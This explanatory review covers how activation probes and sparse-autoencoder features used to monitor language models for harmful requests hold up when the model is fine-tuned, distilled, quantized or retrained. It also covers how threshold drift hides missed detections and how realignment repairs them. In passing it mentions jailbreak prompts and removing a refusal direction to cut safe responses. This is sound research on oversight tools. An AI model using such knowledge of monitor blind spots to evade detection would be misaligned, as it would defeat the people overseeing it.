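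Kozlov (2025) reports that Huth worries about brain decoding being used for surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. Huth and Horikawa both say that their own models don't cross a line, because they require participants' consent and can't discern private thoughts. Huth qualifies the point about private thoughts, saying, "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet." But the converter itself requires only usable recordings, and consent depends on whoever controls the scanner and the data.

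## Using a probe unchanged on models trained from the same base

Tang and Huth needed a converter because two people's brains never had a common set of voxels. A successor model, however, starts as an exact copy of its base, so a probe gives the same scores on both before further training begins. Training then changes the weights gradually, and the old probe works as long as the activations it reads stay close enough to what they were in the base model.

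Tsatsos cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning mostly reused the base model's computations. Fine-tuning could still shift those computations enough to make an unchanged probe inaccurate, so he tested directly whether the probe works on fine-tuned models.

### A probe for harmful requests on eight successors

His four base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, where the last number is the approximate size in billions of parameters. Each had two successors. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made one successor, a reasoning model, by training the base on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger model R1. The base model's own developer made the other, a chat model, by instruction tuning.

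To check whether the probe did more than recognise alarming words, Tsatsos sorted the XSTest prompts into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. He held out one group at a time for testing, so a probe tested on "kill a Python process" had not been trained on any prompts of that kind.

He also measured the rotation of the safety direction, which is the angle between that direction in the base model and in each successor. The safety direction points from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

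| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe, AUC | Refitted probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
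| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Reusing the probe instead of training a new one lowers AUC by 0.006 to 0.033, which is the gap between the last two columns. For most purposes, avoiding the work of training a new probe is worth that small loss.

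The results for any one model are uncertain because there are only eight groups of prompts. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.045 to +0.039, and Tsatsos warns that even this interval is too narrow because the training sets overlap. The agreement across four families is more convincing than any single result. On his second set of prompts, refitting gained at most about 0.02 on the distilled models and up to 0.06 on the instruction-tuned models, although the frozen probe did better than the refitted one on one of the instruction-tuned models.

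The study doesn't cover models made by reinforcement learning alone, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Tsatsos tried the public checkpoints of this kind, but their activations had hardly changed. Their average cosine similarity with the base model's activations was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The frozen probe kept working, as expected after so little change, so this result doesn't show whether it would work on models from developers who use reinforcement learning more heavily.

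### Why a large rotation costs so little

A simple model shows why the probe still works after a rotation of 35 degrees. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two clouds, each with spread σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. A probe measures only the position along its weight vector. If that vector points from one centre to the other, the average scores differ by D, and the separation is d′ = D/σ.

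Now suppose the successor's safety direction lies at an angle θ to the old weight vector. Along that vector, the centres are only D cos θ apart. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The frozen probe therefore has

d′ (frozen) = (D cos θ)/σ = cos θ × d′ (refitted)

At 30 degrees it keeps 87% of the separation, at 60 degrees half, and at 90 degrees nothing.

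AUC falls by even less. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with spread σ, the difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has mean d′σ and spread σ√2. The chance that this difference is positive is Φ(d′/√2), the formula for AUC given earlier. On the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, the refitted probe's AUC of 0.923 corresponds to a d′ of 2.02. A rotation of 31.2 degrees should reduce d′ to 1.72 and the AUC to 0.889.

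The frozen probe actually scored 0.903. In all four distilled models, it kept more of the separation than the angle predicts. It kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, in the order of the table, compared with predictions of 82% to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where movement doesn't affect the score.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can help. Say the centres of the two clouds differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.15) in the successor, which is a rotation of 30 degrees. A probe that reads only the first coordinate still gets a separation of 2. If both coordinates have a spread of 1, a refitted probe could reach 2.31, so the frozen one keeps 87%, as predicted. But if the second coordinate has a spread of 3, a refitted probe could reach only 2.04, and the frozen one keeps 98%. Real clouds are unlikely to be round,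 so the angle alone can't determine the loss.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, because it consists of four averages with wide intervals and the instruction-tuned models don't show the pattern consistently. The safety direction rotated by only 17 degrees in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, and the frozen probe kept 88% of the separation. The probe kept more on the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the direction rotated twice as far. It is clearer that an auditor who wants to know whether a probe still works should test it on labelled prompts, because the angle doesn't predict this reliably.

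To check whether further training had moved the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from the 35 ways to split eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three separated long prompts from short ones, prompts that open with "How" from the rest, and prompts with a capitalised word after the first word from those without.

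In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction rotated slightly more than any of the 35 split directions, and in the fourth, slightly less than any of them. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation evidently rotates most directions by about this much. That is reassuring for other probes, but it doesn't show they would stay accurate, because Tsatsos tested only probes for harmful requests on successor models.

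The probes' performance fell far more when the prompts changed than when the model did. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, Tsatsos's probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in his second set, even in the base models, before any transfer. If a probe misses harmful requests after an update, an auditor could easily blame the new model when the real cause is a change in users' requests.

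### Reading the text or reading the answer

Tsatsos gave the instruction-tuned models raw prompts, without their usual chat format. He applied his probes to the last few words of the request, not to the position where a chat model prepares its reply. *Represented but misread* compares the two positions in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their chat versions.

The models read German texts, each followed by a question about whether a human or an AI had written it. One set of probes predicted the author from activations averaged over the text, and another from activations at the last position in the prompt, where the answer forms. The study then tested the base model's probes on the finished model, and vice versa. Unlike Tsatsos, it rescaled each model's activations by that model's own averages and spreads. This corrects for any uniform shift and needs no labels, but it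 makes the test a little easier than reusing a frozen probe.

At the text itself, the probes lost almost nothing on average. But many of them had reached the highest score the test could register, so a small loss wouldn't have shown. The short chat messages are the most informative case because the probes scored below that maximum on them. The largest loss on these messages in any model was 0.16 in d′.

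At the answer position, the loss in d′ grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A probe with a d′ of 2.5 has an AUC of 0.96. Losing 0.7 would lower the AUC to 0.90, and losing 1.9 would lower it to 0.66. In four of the six families, even refitted probes at this position did worse on at least one kind of text than in the base model, so no choice of weights could recover all of the information.

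A further experiment helps explain the difference. In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the study replaced one version's activations with the other's at selected positions and checked whether the answer changed. From the 14th of 32 layers onward, swapping the activations at the text had no effect, but swapping those after the text, at the question and the cue for the answer, transferred much or all of the difference between the versions. Further training had mainly changed how the models use the text when processing the question. The results were less clear-cut in the lower layers, where the text's own activations also contributed in Apertus.

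This gives a reason to expect frozen probes to work for properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful or who wrote a text. It also suggests that they may fail at predicting what a model is about to do, because a probe for that would most naturally read the positions near the answer, which further training changes most.

The authorship probes were more sensitive to the kind of text than to the version of the model. When the study applied probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages within the same model, they tended to score human-written messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

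### Probes whose labels come from the model

Harmfulness and authorship are facts about the prompt, but two other studies used labels that depend on the model, which makes them closer to reading a model's goals.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked a base model for estimates that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, so it gives a number, which they treated as the model's opinion without claiming it was true. They then gave the model the neutral text "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, and trained a linear probe to predict the number from the activations at the last token.

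Next, they applied the probe to the instruction-tuned version's activations for the same sentence. To find out what that model would have answered, they used two jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. One gave five worked examples, and the other asked the model to play an unscrupulous character. They did this with two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B, using countries, occupations, political figures and made-up names.

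For many attributes, the base model's probe predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model. It did best on countries and often failed on political figures and made-up names. In many of those failures, the probe trained on the instruction-tuned model also did poorly, which suggests there was little information that any linear probe could use.

A probe may fail in this design because the representation moved or because the new model gives different answers, which makes labels from the base model out of date. Successes are easier to interpret, since both the representation and the answers must have carried over. But Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which doesn't change if every prediction is 20 points too high, and they reported only the best layer. Their results show that a frozen probe can put occupations in roughly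 the right order, but not that it can predict the right numbers.

A model also changes a lot during its original training, before any fine-tuning. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, then used the same probes unchanged on later checkpoints. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming.

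Their most successful probe is a small transformer that reads activations from many layers of the model. When trained on the checkpoint at step 200,000 of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, it had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. On Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the last checkpoint, while a probe refitted to that checkpoint scored 0.786. A probe could thus be reused across most of a training run, with an AUC about 0.04 lower than after refitting.

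These results are weak evidence about whether linear probes transfer, because the linear probes had an average AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint they were trained on, barely better than chance (0.5). The AUC of a third type of probe, which made small adjustments to the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between step 200,000 and the end of training. Liu and colleagues explain that such adjustments go out of date as the model's weights change.

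A probe could also succeed here simply by recognising difficulty. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so the probe would keep working on later checkpoints without detecting anything about the model's ability. An experiment that the researchers designed to test robustness bears on this possibility. They added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which lowered its average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third of the model's decline, though it still ranked the questions about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.76.

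A probe meant to track a change in the model can therefore produce good rankings across checkpoints largely because of what stays constant in the inputs. For a goal probe, that would be what the prompts are about.

### Carrying over a whole dictionary of features

The studies described so far moved one probe at a time. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can test thousands of directions at once. This small network learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, such as Python programming, so they can serve as probes without anyone having to label training data. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers have a strong reason to reuse one.

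Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.9% of the performance, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.0%. This scale is generous and makes the two dictionaries look nearly interchangeable, because its zero point is a model with the activations wiped out. By a stricter measure, the base dictionary explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, while the chat model's own dictionary explained 69%.

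The method failed in two ways. The transferred dictionaries couldn't reconstruct the unusually large activations of under 1% of tokens, mostly line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. These errors spread through the rest of the computation, so the researchers had to leave those tokens out. The dictionaries also failed to transfer on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat models had unusually different weights. In a separate test, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also found a serious loss on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, but a tolerable one on Mistral-7B. Some individual Gemma features still seemed to carry over.

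A common base therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. The Gemma result suggests that comparing the two models' weights could warn of a failure before a probe is reused, and this is easy for anyone who has both sets. The problem with large activations also took little extra training to fix. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base dictionary further on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of general text, and it then matched a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

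*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Using the base models' dictionaries on chat models and chat text increased the unexplained variance by 7% to 8%. The change of text added about 5%, and the change of model added only 2% to 3%.

The old dictionaries described the new model's activations even where these differed from the old model's, but the set of active features changed. Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift. The two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on between 13% and 17% of tokens. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67 of them.

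Some researchers use a frozen dictionary to measure such drift. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs one unchanged dictionary on every checkpoint of a training run and defines the drift of feature f as

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(0) is the feature's average activation at the start and ā_f(T) its average at the end. A dictionary refitted at every checkpoint would have different features each time, leaving nothing fixed to compare. But a falling average is ambiguous. The model may be using the concept less, or it may have rotated the concept's direction away from the one in the dictionary.

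Drift in the features involved in refusal could matter for safety. Galichin and colleagues identified the 64 features in the Gemma-2-2B base model that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%.

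This seems to conflict with Tsatsos's finding that a base model's probe for harmful requests keeps working. But Galichin and colleagues took activations just before the reply, at the end of the chat format, while Tsatsos took them from the request itself. Because a base model has no chat format, the end of the prompt also differs between the two models, so some of the difference in features may come from the format rather than from training. A probe also needs only one direction that still separates the classes, however many other features have changed. A probe on the request could therefore keep flagging harmful prompts even though the features that determine whether the model refuses them have changed. Fine-tuning is most likely to break a frozen probe that reads those features.

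## What further training does to a probe left unchanged

Frozen probes for harmful requests mostly still worked after the updates that Tsatsos tested, but a base model's refusal features mostly no longer fit the chat model. Further training may change the direction of the signal a probe reads, weaken the signal, or leave it in place but shift all the probe's scores up or down. An auditor can tell these cases apart by comparing the frozen probe with a refitted one and counting how many harmless prompts the frozen probe flags.

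| Effect of the update | AUC of the frozen probe | AUC of a refitted probe | Harmless prompts flagged at the old threshold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal moves | Falls | Stays about the same | May change | Realign or refit |
| The signal weakens | Falls | Falls | May change | No complete remedy |
| All scores shift | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes | Set a new threshold |

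A single update can have more than one of these effects.

### Twelve routine updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, after the kinds of updates developers make to a finished model. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used LoRA adapters, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources than retraining the whole model.

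An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,584 rows and columns, it contains 12.8 million numbers. At the size Duan used, B and A together contain about 115,000, and training changes only B and A. One adapter taught the model to follow general instructions, another covered safety and refusals, and a third taught it to rewrite text without personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, which made six updates. The seventh was a safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model, a method called QLoRA.

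Duan trained four kinds of probe on the original models, to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations (using prompts built from templates), and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the last one a refusal probe, although its labels mark whether the prompt was unsafe, not whether the model refused. Every probe read the last token of the prompt in chat format, at one of six layers, and Duan trained five copies of each on different subsets of the data. Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and copy.

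| Update | Median change in AUC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Adapter as an add-on | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization aims to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning does not, so it makes sense that the probes still worked after quantization. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the probes worked less well after fine-tuning because of the change in the weights, not because of how the software applied it.

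The number of combinations makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because neighbouring layers and copies of the same probe tend to succeed or fail together, and a merged adapter doesn't count as a separate one. The fine-tuning results therefore rest mainly on four adapters for each of two models. However, Duan repeated the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky training run doesn't explain the losses.

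The kind of probe mattered about as much as the kind of update.

| Probe | AUC before the update | Median change | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| "Refusal" (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. When only fine-tuning is counted, at least 82% of the personal-information probes lost 0.05 or more, compared with at most 12% of the refusal probes.

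Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces personal information more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness because personal information is a fine detail of the text, represented in directions along which activations vary little. The training topic doesn't seem to be the main cause. One of the adapters was trained specifically to handle personal information, but in a follow-up with three of the updates, the personal-information probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 in each case.

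Duan also trained a model to predict the losses from facts known before anyone tests the updated system, such as the layer, the kind of update and how well the probe separated the classes. For kinds of update missing from its training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. On an unseen language model, it did little better than simple averages (0.67 compared with 0.64). Because the data came from only two language models, the predictions can't replace retesting, though they are a reasonable way to decide which probes to retest first.

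### Realigning a signal that has moved

Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. The models still encoded the information, but in a direction that the old probes' weights no longer matched.

Refitting requires labels, so Duan also tried a realignment map, fitted on unlabelled prompts. The map is a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ into an estimate of the old one. The old probe then reads the translated activation:

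score = w · (Ah′) + b

The method is the same in principle as the converter Tang and Huth fitted between two people's brains.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations. In 105 of them, the frozen probe hadn't lost enough AUC to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised it above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the results were well above it. The best realigned personal-information probes reached an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the best harmful-request probes reached 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on pairing each prompt's two activations correctly.

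Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found an even more severe loss that was just as repairable. Dingeto trained small language models of up to 160 million parameters and probed them for specific content, such as the place named in a story. After 1,500 more training steps, the old probes performed close to chance. An affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant, restored their original performance in all nine cases tested.

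A rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or otherwise distorting the activations along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions, so the Procrustes method used in hyperalignment would not have been enough here.

Further training often makes a signal easier for a refitted probe to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, to train probes that detect whether a statement is true. After each stage of post-training, refitted probes made fewer errors than probes on the base model, regardless of how many labels they were trained on. A frozen probe can therefore fall further behind a refitted one even if its AUC does not drop.

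Realignment doesn't always close that gap. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe an anonymous study, *Fighting the Drift*, that followed frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Realignment closed much of it, but realigned probes sometimes still did worse than refitted ones, or even worse than frozen ones. Realignment is probably less reliable than Duan's perfect record suggests.

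### When refitting recovers only part of the loss

The clearest drop in probe performance under reinforcement learning comes from a test of memory. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that assign a one-word task to each of several names, then add distracting words and ask for one name's task. They used a probe to try to read the right answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, and tracked its performance across public checkpoints of a model trained by reinforcement learning on programming.

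Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe and to 0.792 with probes refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss. These figures are shares of correct answers, not AUC values, so they can't be compared directly with Duan's results.

Part of the information may have disappeared, or it may now be in a form that a linear probe can't read. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison doesn't separate a rotation from a loss of information. The model's own accuracy on the task with ten names to remember also fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps of this training, which fits with a weaker signal. But in another measurement, they found no clear trend in refitted probes during training on code, so the size of the unrecoverable loss is uncertain.

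The result partly fills a gap left by Tsatsos, whose reinforcement-learning checkpoints had barely changed from their base. An auditor who knows only that a developer used reinforcement learning can't tell how far the activations moved.

Dingeto gives a clearer example of a fading signal. In one experiment, Dingeto trained a model alongside linear classifiers that had to detect whether certain words appeared in the recent text. This pushed the model to keep that information readable, and new probes could then detect the words with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. Dingeto then removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training. Even for newly fitted probes, the AUC fell to 0.83–0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79–0.81 after 2,000, close to the 0.77–0.79 for a model that had never had the extra training.

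A realignment map could not have reversed that decline, because it can only translate information that the new activations still contain. Applying the classifiers at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.85–0.90. A developer could therefore keep chosen information readable through later training, but would have to decide in advance what a probe might need and have labels for it throughout.

### Why some frozen probes keep working

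Tsatsos's frozen probes lost at most 0.011 AUC, while more than two-fifths of Duan's lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because Tsatsos tested models distilled on 800,000 examples, while Duan tested fully trained models with small adapters added.

One reason the two studies' results differ is that their probes detect different things. Tsatsos used XSTest, the prompts on which Duan's most stable probe was trained, and the results on those prompts are fairly close. Duan's most fragile probes were trained to detect personal information, which Tsatsos didn't test.

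But the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim report that in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals and also tested probes on XSTest. Their standard probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points of AUC across layers. Training that targets refusal may damage this signal more than general instruction tuning does, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

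*Represented but misread* found that a probe's losses also depend on where in the text it reads. Tsatsos's probes read the request, while Duan's read the last token of the chat format, just before the model replies, where losses tend to be larger. Duan also found a difference by position in a small check of twelve cases, in which probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

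How much an update appears to harm a probe can depend on the layer tested. Shire and Kim chose the best layer on the old model before testing each update. AUC at that layer never changed by more than 0.006, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. Duan gave equal weight to six fixed layers, including some that a developer might not have chosen for a working probe.

Dingeto's results and those of Liu and colleagues probably differ for a similar reason. Dingeto's probes for specific words and facts failed within 1,500 steps, while Liu's probes for whether a model would answer correctly still had AUCs of 0.716–0.768 on later checkpoints of Apertus-8B. Liu's probes could rely partly on how hard a question was, but Dingeto's had no similarly stable cue for which place a story had mentioned. Dingeto's models were also much smaller.

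In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) recommend retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after any model update. Shire and Kim report that this advice is based on a drop in accuracy at most layers when probes were moved between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. *NeuroFilter* is a privacy guardrail, and Duan's probes were most fragile on privacy, so the advice is sensible for that use. But accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as on how it ranks examples, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe needs new weights.

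### How a threshold drifts while AUC stays the same

Suppose that a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and catches 75% of the harmful ones. The AUC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983.

An update then adds 1.3 to every score. The threshold is now only 1.03 above the harmless average, so the share of harmless prompts it flags is

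1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.3) = 1 − Φ(1.03) ≈ 0.15

The probe now flags 15% of harmless prompts and catches 98% of harmful ones. The ranking hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.983. A service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would go from 1,000 false alarms to 15,000.

If the update subtracted 1.3 instead, false alarms would almost vanish, but the probe would catch only 26% of harmful prompts. The AUC would again be 0.983. This failure is more dangerous because the people running the service would see fewer alarms and might think the new model was receiving fewer harmful requests.

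Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes for harmful requests on the old version of each model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the new version. The table shows five of their 18 tests.

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, compared with before | Share of harmful prompts caught | AUC |
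|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 times | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 times | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 times | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-tuned | 1.05 times | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

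The first update raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, nearly the same as in the worked example. (The table's 17.4 is a little higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average of ratios over 1,000 ways of dividing the prompts.) A probe at a slightly deeper layer went from flagging 5% of the alarming but safe prompts in XSTest to 48%. Yet the AUC changed by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests, and none of these probes needed attention by Duan's criteria.

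The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine tests that all used a base model as the old version. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that base models cause the increases, because they also formatted the prompts differently in that group. *The Base Case*, an anonymous study they describe, supports that conclusion. It followed probes through the public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and found that rankings held while thresholds drifted, with less drift when the starting model had already been through post-training.

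What the training text is about may also matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on three collections of text, one of general instructions and two about safety. At the layers where the thresholds drifted most, 25 training steps raised the false-positive rate to 1.6 times its target with general instructions, and to 21 and 34 times with the two safety collections. The collection that produced the figure of 34 contained some of the test prompts. Longer training didn't make the damage worse. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, though each result comes from a single training run.

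A change in the spread of scores can also change the false-positive rate. If an update multiplied every score in the worked example by 1.5, the ranking would stay the same, but the probe would flag 6% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Shire and Kim looked at 120 cases in which the false-positive rate had changed substantially. A calculation using both the new average and the new spread came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 86% of cases, compared with 27% when it used the average alone.

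A shift in scores multiplies false alarms more when the threshold is strict, because the tail of a bell curve thins out so quickly. With a 5% target, the threshold in the example would be 1.64, and adding 1.3 to every score would raise false alarms about sevenfold instead of fifteenfold. When Shire and Kim changed the target from 1% to 5% in their tests, the number of updates that at least doubled the false-positive rate fell from ten to five.

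### Resetting the threshold or realigning the activations

The simplest repair is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose the threshold that again flags 1% of them. In the worked example, a new threshold of 3.63 would restore both the false-positive rate and the original 75% detection rate. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the nine tests that started from base models. On average, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

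Resetting the threshold doesn't always return detection to its old level. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. Afterwards, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold and 35.1% once the threshold was reset. The apparent improvement came from flagging far more prompts of all kinds. In most of the other tests, detection after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

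The stored prompts must also resemble the ones the probe will be used on. *The Base Case* found that resetting a threshold on text from a different source left the false-positive rate off target. For example, a company that sets its threshold on short questions can't assume it will work for long documents.

Realignment was less successful at this task. Shire and Kim fitted maps for the nine base-model tests, nine other updates and nine of their own fine-tunes. AUC remained good, but it had hardly fallen before realignment. Maps fitted by ridge regression, the method Tang and Huth used between brains, left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, while Procrustes maps did so in 13.

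One possible explanation is that regression predicts the average outcome, so translated scores vary less than the originals. If their spread shrank to 0.9 in the worked example, the threshold of 2.33 would flag 0.5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Shire and Kim tested this idea and got mixed results.

This doesn't contradict Duan's finding, because Duan judged realignment by AUC. A developer whose probe has lost AUC could realign the activations and then set a new threshold on the translated scores. If the AUC is unchanged, a new threshold may be enough.

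A developer can also easily check the old threshold by counting how many stored harmless prompts it flags in the new model. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2% of the doubled or halved cases. The developer also needs some labelled harmful prompts, because counting harmless ones can't show whether the probe now detects fewer harmful ones.

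### The cost of paired data

Realignment is far easier for language models than for brains. Tang and Huth's film alignment took 70 minutes in the scanner for each new person and produced about 2,100 brain images. Running a thousand short prompts through a model takes little computing on a single graphics processor, and a developer can always run more. One map also works for every probe that reads the same layer, whereas refitting the probes requires separate labels for each property.

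Model activations also vary less between recordings than brain activity does. A person who watches a film twice won't respond in exactly the same way both times. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of processor, the activations differed very slightly at most layers, but the probes' false-positive rates differed by no more than 0.3%. A developer can therefore attribute a large change in the scores to the update.

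Fitting a map requires either the old version of the model or its saved activations for a known set of prompts. This is easy for the developer, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't do it. The two versions also have to process text in comparable ways. Shire and Kim left one Mistral update out of their main results because it split text into different tokens. They also excluded the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3, where the activation lists have different lengths and the old probe can't produce a score without some translation.

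## Carrying a probe between separately trained models

When a developer trains a new generation from fresh random weights, the old and new models are like two different people, and any match between their activations has to come from having learned similar things. If their lists of activations differ in length, as with Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, the old probe can't produce a score.

A probe can fail to transfer even between models with the same number of activations per layer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe from one can produce a score on the other. Bakker and Louizos transferred probes between the chat versions of these models. On multiple-choice questions, the transferred probes had an average AUC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.20 means that the probe ranked most pairs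 of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

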